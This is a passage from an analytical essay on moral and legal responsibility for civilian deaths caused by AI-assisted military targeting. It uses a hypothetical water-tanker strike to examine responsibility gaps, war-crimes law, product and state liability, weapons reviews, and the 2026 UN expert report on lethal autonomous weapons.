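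Autonomous weapons resemble the second policy if they endanger civilians less than an all-human force would. Simpson and Müller make this one of two conditions for using such weapons, and the other is that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. They call it a difficult question whether the weapons will be safer for civilians than human troops.

Their comparison has to cover the whole campaign, because the danger to civilians depends on the number of strikes as well as the accuracy of each. Maven's reported daily capacity, for instance, has grown fivefold. If an army carried out five times as many strikes with half as many errors per strike, civilians would face two and a half times the risk. The tanker software would do badly even on accuracy, because most of the trucks it flags are harmless under the earlier assumptions about its errors. Anyone who released it as a reliable guide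 to targets would therefore deserve blame.

### Whether a gap would matter

Even if nobody is to blame for some deaths, that alone does not make the weapons wrong to use. Sparrow argues that using them fails to respect the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin, he says, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. But he accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame. He condemns a weapon only if such deaths are typical of it, and they may not be typical of a well-tested weapon used within its limits.

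Other critics doubt that AI makes much difference. In Oimann's summary, Patrick Taylor Smith argues that human soldiers also do things their commanders neither ordered nor anticipated, and Dan Saxon argues that people already tolerate similar gaps with other complex weapons. These points show that the problem is old, but not that it is harmless. A fault in widely used software can also recur across thousands of targets, while one soldier's bad judgement has a more limited effect.

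Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain when they occur and why they would be bad. John Danaher thinks people should sometimes welcome them, because it can be better to delegate a decision and leave the gap open. Oimann and Tollon trace part of the dispute to much older disagreements in responsibility theory. They argue that people who write about AI often leave these disagreements unstated and so talk past each other.

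Sparrow's point about the relatives still holds despite most of these replies. The relatives may want someone to punish, but they also want an explanation, and an army could owe them one even if nobody deserved punishment.

### Four gaps in the tanker case

Filippo Santoni de Sio, who helped develop the tracking and tracing conditions, and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, which need not occur together.

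A culpability gap exists when no human deserves blame for a harm that involved AI. The tanker case probably has no such gap. The commander chose the 60-second limit and could have foreseen that nobody can check a target properly in that time. Unless an imminent rocket attack left him no alternative, he deserves at least some of the blame. The tester does too if he kept quiet about known errors. A culpability gap would require good tests on local vehicles, enough time for review, a second source that agreed with the software, and a mistake despite all of these.

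In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot understand or explain what they did. The tanker case almost certainly has this gap. The operator can say only that the screen showed 92%. The analyst doesn't know how the software used the intelligence, and the developer may be unable to say which feature of the image produced the score. Even if all three answered questions honestly, the victims' families would still not learn why the software picked out the tanker.

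Citizens face a public accountability gap if they cannot get an explanation from the officials who acted for them. In this case, that depends mainly on secrecy and on whether the army kept records beyond the approval log, since without them even a willing minister could explain little.

The active responsibility gap opens before anything goes wrong, when the people who design, buy or use a system do not know their obligations to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to meet them. Perhaps the procurement official assumed testing had covered local trucks, the tester assumed operators would have time to compare images, and the commander assumed the official had bought something reliable. In that case, any of them could have prevented the strike by asking one of the others what had been checked.

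The tanker case involves six people, so it also resembles the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a harm and it is hard to divide responsibility among them. Oimann warns against confusing this with a responsibility gap. Individual responsibility does not shrink as more people take part, and the group may still be responsible where no single member deserves the blame. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent. Some now describe the problem with AI as too many people being responsible, which makes it hard to deal with them all in practice.

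### The moral crumple zone

When many people could be held responsible, an organisation can choose one of them to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how this can happen in automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that the last person to handle an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

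The operator is easy to blame because her name is on the approval, while the commander's time limit and the tester's doubts may be in files that nobody opens. Danaher's work suggests another reason she may be blamed. He cites evidence that people look for someone to punish after a morally harmful event, and warns that robots could create a "retribution gap" in which no suitable candidate exists. People looking for someone to punish may then see the operator as suitable because she is available.

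A rule that the operator is always responsible would formally close the responsibility gap, since every strike has an operator who can be named. But the rule would not give her the knowledge or control she would need to deserve the blame. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) describes the result as a human who must answer for outcomes she could not realistically predict or prevent.

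The rule does give operators a reason to look carefully, and it prevents everyone from blaming the software. These are good reasons to blame an operator who ignored a second image or approved targets without reading the screen, but they are no reason to blame one who had nothing more to look at. In that case, the threat of blame may make her refuse every target or just worry more, and it gives the people who could have improved the software or extended the time limit less reason to do so.

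Consent would make the arrangement fairer. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed what Oimann calls "blank check" liability, under which a person who has learned the risks agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever a military robot does. A senior officer could make such a promise and resign or accept punishment if things went wrong. An operator who was ordered to take her post and work within her 60 seconds has made no such promise. Oimann objects that practical arrangements can settle who is liable for a harm but cannot make anyone deserve punishment for it.

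It would be fairer to judge the operator by what she could have done differently. If she knew that the score was unreliable, approving the strike was reckless, and the short time limit is a poor excuse because she could have refused. If she was trained to take the 92% at face value, most of the blame belongs to those who trained her and left the score uncorrected. If she knew the risk but her superiors punished refusals, she and they share the blame.

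### When a human made the choice

Sparrow wrote mainly about weapons that choose their own targets. He accepts that having a human approve every lethal decision avoids his problem for a time, but he expects pressure on armies to remove this step because combat is fast and radio links are vulnerable. He also sees a version of the problem when a human makes the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot may rely on a computer that turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If a wrong icon leads the pilot to shoot down the wrong aircraft, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible.

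Like the pilot, the operator of a decision-support system could have refused to carry out the strike, so it is hard to claim that no human controlled it. She may lack knowledge and time, but the developer, the tester and the commander could usually have given her both. Decision support is therefore less likely than an autonomous weapon to leave nobody culpable, but it is more likely that the wrong person will be blamed.

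Armies use targeting software because humans cannot do all the work themselves, but a human can still review the results, since only what the software flags needs checking. This differs from Matthias's example of a system that detects lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He objects that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. Of the 1,000 trucks in the earlier example, the targeting software flags about 88. One operator needs an hour and a half to review them at one minute each, and about 15 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewing all 1,000 for ten minutes each would take her nearly seven days and nights. Even at ten minutes each, the software still saves most of the work, so a commander who keeps the one-minute limit cannot say that the technology left him no alternative.

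## Who can be held liable under the law

The commander who kept the one-minute limit may deserve blame for the deaths at the water tanker, but a court could convict him only if what he did, knew and intended met the definition of a particular crime. Claims against the software's maker and against the state have their own conditions. According to SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, nobody disputes that humans must stay responsible for autonomous weapons, but the policy debate has paid little attention to how to hold them responsible in practice. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system, so one can only predict how a court would rule on the tanker deaths.

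### The operator's intention

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Article 8 makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(i) War crime of intentionally directing attacks against the civilian population* lists what the prosecutor must prove. An international armed conflict must have existed, and the accused must have known the facts that made it one. She must also have directed an attack against civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting, and intended them to be the target.

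The case against the operator satisfies most of these elements. She knew there was a war, she directed an attack when she approved the strike, and the dead were civilians. The case fails on the last element because she meant to hit a rocket carrier.

Under Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, a crime generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Case Matrix Network records that the judges in the trial of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, treated the choice of target as part of the conduct, so the crime required the accused to have meant to attack civilians.

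An honest mistake about the facts therefore usually defeats the charge. Kevin Jon Heller, the lawyer whose work Bo is answering, gives the example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle he honestly believes is an enemy tank. His belief need not be reasonable, because even a careless operator who makes this mistake does not intend to kill civilians. Judges may still refuse to believe a far-fetched story. Article 8 also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. That charge fails for a similar reason: nothing on the operator's screen showed her who was standing beside the vehicle.

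A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians after the military followed an aid worker's car and mistook the water containers in it for explosives. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, attribute the mistaken identification to overreliance on data. The US Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

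### Taking a known risk

Lawyers disagree about whether people who see a risk to civilians and go ahead anyway can be held liable. This conduct is usually called recklessness or, in continental legal systems, *dolus eventualis*. Definitions vary, but both terms cover someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts it. The disagreement could matter for the operator, since anyone who reads a score of 92% knows there is some chance that the vehicle is something else.

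Who can be held liable depends on the treaty, as Bo (2022) explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Additional Protocol I punishes people who attack civilians "wilfully", which lawyers have interpreted to include recklessness. The Rome Statute excludes recklessness, and opinions differ on whether it also excludes *dolus eventualis*. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) interprets the *Katanga* judgment as excluding it too. Recklessly approving an attack on civilians could therefore be a crime before a national court that applies the Protocol's standard but not at the ICC.

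In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argues that the ICC's crime should include some risk-taking, because this would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-supported attack may kill civilians. But she concludes that even this lower standard would often not be met, because working with a machine changes what people notice and understand.

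The tanker case supports her argument. If the army taught the operator to treat 92% as confirmation, she never consciously accepted a risk to civilians, so automation bias helps her defence. A colleague who had noticed the software's mistakes, complained about them and then approved the strike under pressure would be more likely to be convicted. Lowering the standard further, to plain carelessness, would remove this oddity, but it would also expose soldiers to prosecution for ordinary misjudgements in a job where they seldom have complete information.

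It is also harder to hold an operator liable if she only supervises an autonomous weapon, because her fault would be a failure to stop it. Humanitarian law requires her to verify targets and suspend unlawful attacks, but Bo points out that breaching these duties is not in itself a war crime under either Additional Protocol I or the Rome Statute. Most national systems treat failing to act as equivalent to acting if the person had a duty to prevent the harm, and Additional Protocol I obliges states to punish grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars still disagree about what the deletion means. In any case, the operator must have been able to act, which is doubtful if she had only two seconds. Decision-support systems avoid the question of liability for omissions, because nothing happens until the operator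 presses the button.

### The commander and the missing crime

A person who orders a crime is liable for it under Article 25 of the Rome Statute. The commander ordered attacks on rocket carriers, which is lawful, so he is liable for ordering a crime only if he knew what was really on the list.

Suppose the tester has told the commander that about 79 of the 88 trucks the software flags are harmless, and he orders strikes on the whole list with a minute's review for each. He cannot tell which strikes will kill civilians, but without an effective review, the first two alone would have a 99% chance of hitting at least one harmless truck. Bo says that the intent requirement covers someone who is virtually certain that civilians will die, and a prosecutor could argue that the commander had that certainty. His lawyer would reply that he expected the operators to catch the mistakes. The best evidence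 against that defence would be that he gave them only a minute to review each strike.

The commander's order might also amount to an indiscriminate attack, which strikes military targets and civilians without distinction. Humanitarian law prohibits such attacks, but Bo notes that neither treaty makes violating the rule of distinction in this way a separate war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and later the ICC prosecuted indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. She considers this an awkward fit, because the attacker has typically risked civilians' lives without aiming at them. About 90% of the trucks on the commander's list are harmless, but no one knows how many errors make a system indiscriminate. Bo asks in her 2025 article whether the limit is 50% or 70%, and calls the question complex.

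If the commander knew nothing about the error rate, the obvious charge is command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, a commander is liable for crimes that forces under his effective control committed because he failed to control them properly. The prosecution must also show that he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit those crimes, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, and a commander who sets a 60-second limit without asking for test results could well meet that standard.

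But the charge against the commander fails at the first requirement. The operator made an honest mistake, so she committed no crime for which he could be held responsible. The problem is even clearer with autonomous weapons. According to Rethinking SLIC, command responsibility depends on an underlying crime, and a robot cannot have the guilty mind that a crime requires.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to solve this by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that commanders would answer for what the software does. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, so these people could be held liable too. They also propose a form of accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They prefer these changes to strict liability, which some other lawyers recommend and which requires no proof of fault.

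The proposal would cover the tanker commander, but only by dropping the requirement that stopped the charge. Software has no intentions, so the court would have to accept an underlying "crime" without the mental element that makes a human's act criminal. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and forbids them to extend definitions by analogy, so this step would be hard to defend without an amendment. A procurement official who signed a contract two years earlier also probably did not have effective control over anything on the day.

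In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies. But he later calls it a key mechanism that could convict a commander who deploys a weapon with serious, foreseeable defects. His first claim describes the ICC's rule better, though the second is a reasonable account of what a better rule might do.

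### Appropriate care

In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024) thinks that existing law is adequate for holding commanders liable. West, a law professor and former Canadian armoured officer, starts with the phrase "appropriate care" in a US-drafted political declaration on military AI. She takes it to mean that commanders and operators make conscious decisions for each situation, based on how the system works, their training on it, what they know about the target and its surroundings, and the requirements of humanitarian law.

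West says that before relying on AI to choose targets, a commander must therefore find out how many of the people and objects in the area are of doubtful status and how well the system tells military from civilian ones. The commander must also know how often the system receives new data, how it weighs new data against old, and whether it tends to hold fire in ambiguous cases. Another question is whether it can be set to spare targets that the law would allow but the rules of engagement do not. If available analysts would do better than the system in the situation at hand, West says, the law forbids the commander to rely on it.

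The tanker commander falls well short of this standard. Asking the tester the second question would have revealed that the score was a poor guide to how the system would handle local trucks. The deaths also fall outside the cases in which West would excuse everyone. Following the lawyer Afonso Seixas-Nunes, she distinguishes malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, from errors, which are unforeseeable software failures, and neither involves human fault. The confusion of tankers with rocket carriers was foreseeable because ordinary testing would have revealed it.

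West concludes that a commander who did not take "appropriate care" is liable if a war crime follows. That condition matters because a commander's carelessness does not turn an operator's honest mistake into a war crime. West also acknowledges that "appropriate care" is not a standard in humanitarian or criminal law. Still, a commander who fails her test has probably broken the duty to take precautions. His own army could discipline him for that, and the state would be responsible for it.

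### Developers, companies and officials

The developer, the tester and the procurement official are further from the strike, so the obvious charge against them is complicity. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, there must be a crime to aid, and the person who aids it must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The developer sold software for finding rocket carriers, so the charge meets neither requirement.

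Purpose is a demanding test. In 1946 a British military court convicted the owner of the firm that supplied Zyklon B gas to Nazi concentration camps, along with his deputy, on a charge that they had known what the gas was for. It is uncertain whether the ICC would convict a supplier who knew about a crime but wanted only the money. The ICC could not try the company itself. France led a proposal to give the Court jurisdiction over companies, as *Of Code and Consequence* recounts, but it failed amid concern that many national legal systems did not hold companies criminally liable.

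An executive might instead be liable as a civilian superior. The test in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* is stricter than the one for commanders because it requires that she knew of her subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Her subordinates are the engineers, not the soldiers who use the product. Bo also sees problems with causation. The code may be written years before the strike and thousands of kilometres away, so a court would ask what the developer could foresee, which may be impossible to establish if the model is opaque.

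Civil law looks more promising, because a claim for a defective product does not require a guilty mind. A screen that shows 92% for a probably harmless vehicle could count as defective, or at least as sold without a proper warning. Some carmakers, such as Volvo, intend to accept liability for accidents their self-driving cars cause. In the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro points out that a car is supposed to keep people safe, whereas a weapon is supposed to harm them.

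US law protects military suppliers in two further ways. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a father claimed that his son, a Marine pilot, had drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch would not open under water. The Supreme Court ruled that suppliers are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. A developer who knew about the confusion with tankers would therefore be protected only if it had warned the government.

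In 1992, a US federal appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of people who died when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner. The relatives had sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. The court held that nobody owes a duty of care in combat to those against whom the military directs force, even by mistake. By that reasoning, the families of those who died at the tanker would lose in a US court before anyone examined how the software worked.

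### Weapons reviews

States are supposed to catch such faults before anyone uses the product. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. In a review, lawyers examine what the weapon is for, how it works and how it performed in tests. Each state conducts its own reviews, and no outside body checks the results.

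Autonomous weapons clearly need an Article 36 review. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision-support software too, though an army could say that such software fires nothing and only helps people find targets, as maps and binoculars do without needing a review. The case for review is strongest where the software shapes what gets hit. Bo points out that an army could convert some decision-support systems into autonomous weapons by removing the human step. If a state had left a system unreviewed because a human had to approve its output, the state would at least need to review the system before removing that step.

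A review of the tanker software would have been useful only if it also covered the conditions of use, including the one minute allowed per target and the kinds of truck in the area. Using the same program might be lawful in a desert with ten minutes for each vehicle. Retraining the model could also make an earlier review obsolete.

A state breaches Article 36 if it fails to review a weapon or reviews it carelessly. Bo cites the criminal lawyer Paola Gaeta, who suggests that the reviewers themselves might face charges, but only if the article binds individuals as well as states.

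### The state and the families

A claim against a state can succeed without a guilty individual. The claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it broke an international obligation. West explains that everything a state's armed forces do in an armed conflict is attributable to it, even if they exceed their orders. The same applies to designing, programming and activating an autonomous weapon. Mako thinks attribution is harder when a machine acts unpredictably without specific human direction. West argues, more convincingly, that a state accepts the risk when it deploys a system it knows to be probabilistic. This dispute doesn't affect the tanker case, because a soldier approved the strike.

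The second requirement needs more argument, because killing civilians by mistake does not always break the law. If the army had done everything feasible to verify the target, the state might owe nothing. Here the army could have checked a second source of images or allowed more time, and no emergency excused the hurry, so it would have breached the duty to take precautions. On these facts, only the claim against the state plainly succeeds. The state would have to stop the practice, give assurances that it will not recur, and make full reparation.

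The families may still receive nothing. Under the general rules that West describes, the injured state invokes responsibility, but the victims' government may be too weak or dependent to do so. If the families sue in another country themselves, they face the immunity that states have in foreign courts. In US courts, the law bars claims arising from combat. Mako adds that even if a case goes ahead, claimants may not be able to get the evidence because the system's design and training data are classified.

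The state that carries out a strike largely controls the evidence about it. States must repress grave breaches of humanitarian law and suppress other violations, and they cannot do this without investigating. According to Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult*, the law gives little guidance on how to investigate. It does not specify what evidence to collect, and states decide how much is enough for a charge. The ICRC recommends that states use all feasible means to collect and preserve evidence.

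AI can help or hinder such an investigation. Digital logs may record the moments before a strike better than anyone's memory, but even a complete log may show only a model's inputs and outputs. An investigator has to decide whether the tanker deaths came from misconduct, a technical fault or a wider failure in how the army works. Critics already accuse states of calling too many such incidents accidents. Blaming the software would give the army another way to call deaths accidental and avoid asking who set the 60 seconds.

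### War torts, or the law as it stands

*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report, argued that commanders and operators would escape criminal liability for what fully autonomous weapons did except in rare cases, such as deliberate misuse. It also argued that immunities and the difficulty of proving a defect would defeat most civil claims. The report called for a ban on these weapons, but a ban would not cover the tanker case, since a human approved that strike.

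In *War Torts* (2022), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof writes that "the law of armed conflict has a built-in accountability gap", a line Bo quotes. The law punishes people for serious violations and holds states responsible for unlawful acts, but it doesn't require anyone to compensate civilians for lawful, unintended harm. Crootof proposes an international system of "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. Families would no longer need to prove what the operator intended or that the review was too short. The state would also have a financial reason to fix its software.

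Her proposal has obvious weaknesses. States would have to agree to pay for attacks they consider legal, and someone would have to establish that their strikes caused the harm, often in places investigators cannot reach. A rich army might treat the payments as a running cost. Human Rights Watch had already objected to compensation without fault, arguing that money alone does not hold anybody accountable. Still, if the payments reached families, they would be better than a right to reparation that the families cannot enforce.

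West considers worries about an accountability gap overblown, because command and state responsibility work at least as well for AI as for older weapons. The US government also says that existing rules are enough if states design and review weapons with those rules in mind. West's comparison is largely right, but it sets a low standard, because Crootof's complaint applies to older weapons too.

### Old gaps and new ones

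To separate the two, suppose a human analyst, instead of software, had looked at the trucks in the tanker case and told the operator he was 92% sure. The operator would still have made an honest mistake. The commander would still have no subordinate's crime to answer for, as long as the analyst was honest too. The state would still be responsible for the hasty check, and the families would still face immunity and secrecy. The need to prove intent, the uncertain status of indiscriminate attacks, the lack of any crime of careless verification and the weakness of victims' remedies are all older than AI.

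But a court can examine the analyst's state of mind. If he had known that he could not tell the trucks apart and said 92% anyway, he might be guilty under a law that punishes recklessness. The commander could then be liable for failing to prevent the analyst's crime. Software that makes the same false claim commits no crime, so the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. An investigator can also ask the analyst what he saw in the picture, while the developer of a neural network may be unable to explain how it reached its result.

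When an autonomous weapon strikes without an operator's approval, it is unclear whose act the attack was. Any charge against a person who was watching depends on the law of omissions, which is unsettled on when someone is liable for failing to act.

Heller accepts that AI will leave some deaths unpunished, but he thinks this matters only if it leaves more unpunished than human soldiers already do. Bo rejects that standard. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how the person preparing a strike can blame the commander's pressure while the commander blames the intelligence, until everyone involved believes someone else was at fault. Software gives each of them one more thing to blame. Bo expects prosecutors to turn from people who meant to kill civilians to people who failed to supervise a system whose risks they could foresee. For that to work, courts or states would have to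 change the mental element for all attacks, since a rule limited to AI would not have helped the families in Kabul.

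## What states and suppliers have committed to in writing

Courts could do little for the families of the people who died at the water tanker. The army could have done more before the strike by adopting its own rules, such as a minimum time for each review or a requirement to show operators the software's test results. Some governments have written down what they expect of people who use autonomous weapons, and states have spent more than a decade at the UN in Geneva trying to agree on common wording. These texts differ in whom they bind and how firmly, and most cover only weapons that can attack without a person's approval.

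### The American directive

The Pentagon issued its main text, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. The directive was still the foundation of US policy in May 2026, when Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani described it in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

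The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. US diplomats maintain that the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon, the mission and even the function within a weapon. For example, Mako and Al-Thani say a defence against drones may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a city. They take the directive to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand the system, intervene, and override it when necessary. That reading is generous, because the phrase itself only requires a design that leaves room for judgement, which a commander could exercise hours before the attack.

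The directive is firmer about what must happen before a weapon reaches the troops. Developers must verify that the software works as intended and test it in realistic conditions, and lawyers must review it. Under the 2023 version, senior Pentagon officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised defences against missile attacks are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approval if the military need is urgent. Commanders and operators must be trained to understand what the weapon can and cannot do.

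An army with the same directive might not have applied these rules to the tanker software, since it could argue, as with weapons reviews, that a program that only lists targets is not a weapon. Even if the directive applied, an official who thought one minute "appropriate" would not obviously be breaking it.

The directive binds only the department's own staff. Officials who ignore it may face discipline, but victims' families cannot sue under it, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without any other state's consent. It is good evidence of what the department has told its staff to do, but checking whether they did it would require the test reports, the training records and the number of waivers. Mako and Al-Thani fear that the flexible standard could become a formality in future wars unless the US makes systems easier to explain, requires tighter control of high-risk functions and adds minimum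 rules for reviewing targets, which might have given the tanker operator more than a minute.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a broader policy, JSP 936, in 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including decision support as well as weapons. Like the American directive, however, it consists of a ministry's internal instructions.

### From principles to a draft

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts prepares the texts by consensus, so a single state can block any wording. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the US helped to draft. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, and humans cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. In 2023 the group added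 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and that operators need adequate training, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

States then gave the group three years to formulate the elements of an "instrument", a word that could mean a binding treaty or a mere political declaration. The group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had provisional agreement by 18 December 2025. Its central sentence is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to make the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should ensure this by measures that include the following:

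- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, because they limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, for example by learning during use.
- Humans can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
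- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The draft prohibits the use of a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. States "must" ensure that individuals are accountable and must have effective ways to investigate incidents that may involve violations. But they only "should" train personnel, give them clear instructions and understandable screens, and reduce automation bias. The duties that apply after an incident are therefore firmer than the duties to prepare people to prevent one, so a state could investigate every mistaken strike and still deploy poorly trained operators.

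The draft also restates that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out holding the machine responsible, but it does not identify which person is. In the tanker case, the army could accept the sentence and name the operator as the person responsible.

### What changed in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates had cut and softened much of the draft in the last week to reach agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames these changes on "certain states", including Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained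 that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

By the accounts of the group's chair, the delegates and Human Rights Watch, the main changes were these:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Making, storing or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | The chair deleted the paragraph |
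| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its capabilities and limits | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects |

To reach consensus, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, deleted the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" would have weakened obligations that states already have. He left the subject to possible later negotiations.

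A July draft had also required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms, and the final report omits them. This may be the most serious loss for accountability, because an investigator who cannot trace how a weapon came to attack a truck will struggle to say who was at fault, despite the report's emphasis on human responsibility.

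Accounts differ on how far the report narrows the applicable law. Human Rights Watch describes a change from all international law to humanitarian law alone. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that control and human judgement must ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That phrase could include other rules that apply in war, such as some human rights obligations.

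### "Control and human judgement"

Delegates argued at length about the new word order, according to another United Nations transcript. Israel wanted the change because "human judgement and control", taken as one concept, might suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Its delegate argued that humans can also exercise judgement through the design, the mission plan and the decision to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom supported the change, arguing that control includes technical measures as well as human ones, but that the legal judgement must stay human. In March the US had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

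In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group, Human Rights Watch asked for the word "human" to apply to both nouns. The difference would matter for a weapon that a software boundary keeps inside a ten-kilometre square. The boundary is a form of control, and a human may have judged it sufficient before launch, but people may be unable to affect what happens inside the square afterwards.

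The ICRC's delegate told the group that existing law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. The ICRC did not ask for continuous control either. Singapore had pointed out that an air defence system may have only seconds to meet an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The ship's gun on the open sea would satisfy the ICRC's reading, because the captain can foresee and limit what it will hit.

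The sharper disagreement was over whether the listed measures are compulsory. The ICRC considered them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Canada held that they depend on context, that they are not existing obligations, and that a state need not fulfil all of them together. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked making safeguards optional.

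The change on knowledge of the weapon is easy to overlook. In den Bosch explained that an understanding is "difficult to ensure", so states need only ensure that the weapon can be understood. He has a point, since no army can guarantee what a soldier understands. But suppose the tester in the tanker case filed a clear report on the software's errors. Anyone who opened the report could then understand the software's limits, while the operator would know nothing about them. An earlier draft left less room for this because it tied understanding to testing, guidance and training.

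States also limited in advance what they were accepting. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text reflects only obligations that each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that the paragraphs express customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. France said that the text "is not a treaty". The report therefore creates no legal duties by itself, but a government that agreed to it will find it politically harder to claim later that humans have no necessary role.

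### Which systems the report covers

The definition determines whether any of this applies to a given system. The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in these tasks. Before the adoption, in den Bosch said he understood the final version to classify a system by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September.

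On the chair's reading, the definition covers a drone that can attack by itself even when it is set to require approval, because it still has the capability. An army could not avoid the rules by promising to keep the drone on the approval setting.

The chair also distinguished between attacks in which the planners themselves pick out a group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and attacks in which they give the weapon a class of targets and let it find the members. A weapon used in the second way stays within the definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini made almost the same distinction in their example of a column of tanks.

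The tanker software is not covered because it is not part of an integrated combination with a weapon. The report's rules on limits, training, automation bias and accountability could therefore all be in force without applying to the operator and her list. If the army connected the software to armed drones so that a settings change could remove the need for her approval, lawyers could argue that the combined system had the capability in question. The chair's statement doesn't settle that case, and it would help only if somebody had built the connection.

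The talks had always been about autonomous weapons, and delegates who needed consensus had good reason not to widen them. The US-drafted political declaration on military AI, from which West took the phrase "appropriate care", does cover decision support, but it is not legally binding either. States have therefore promised least about systems in which a human formally makes the decision but may not decide anything in practice.

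### The conference in November

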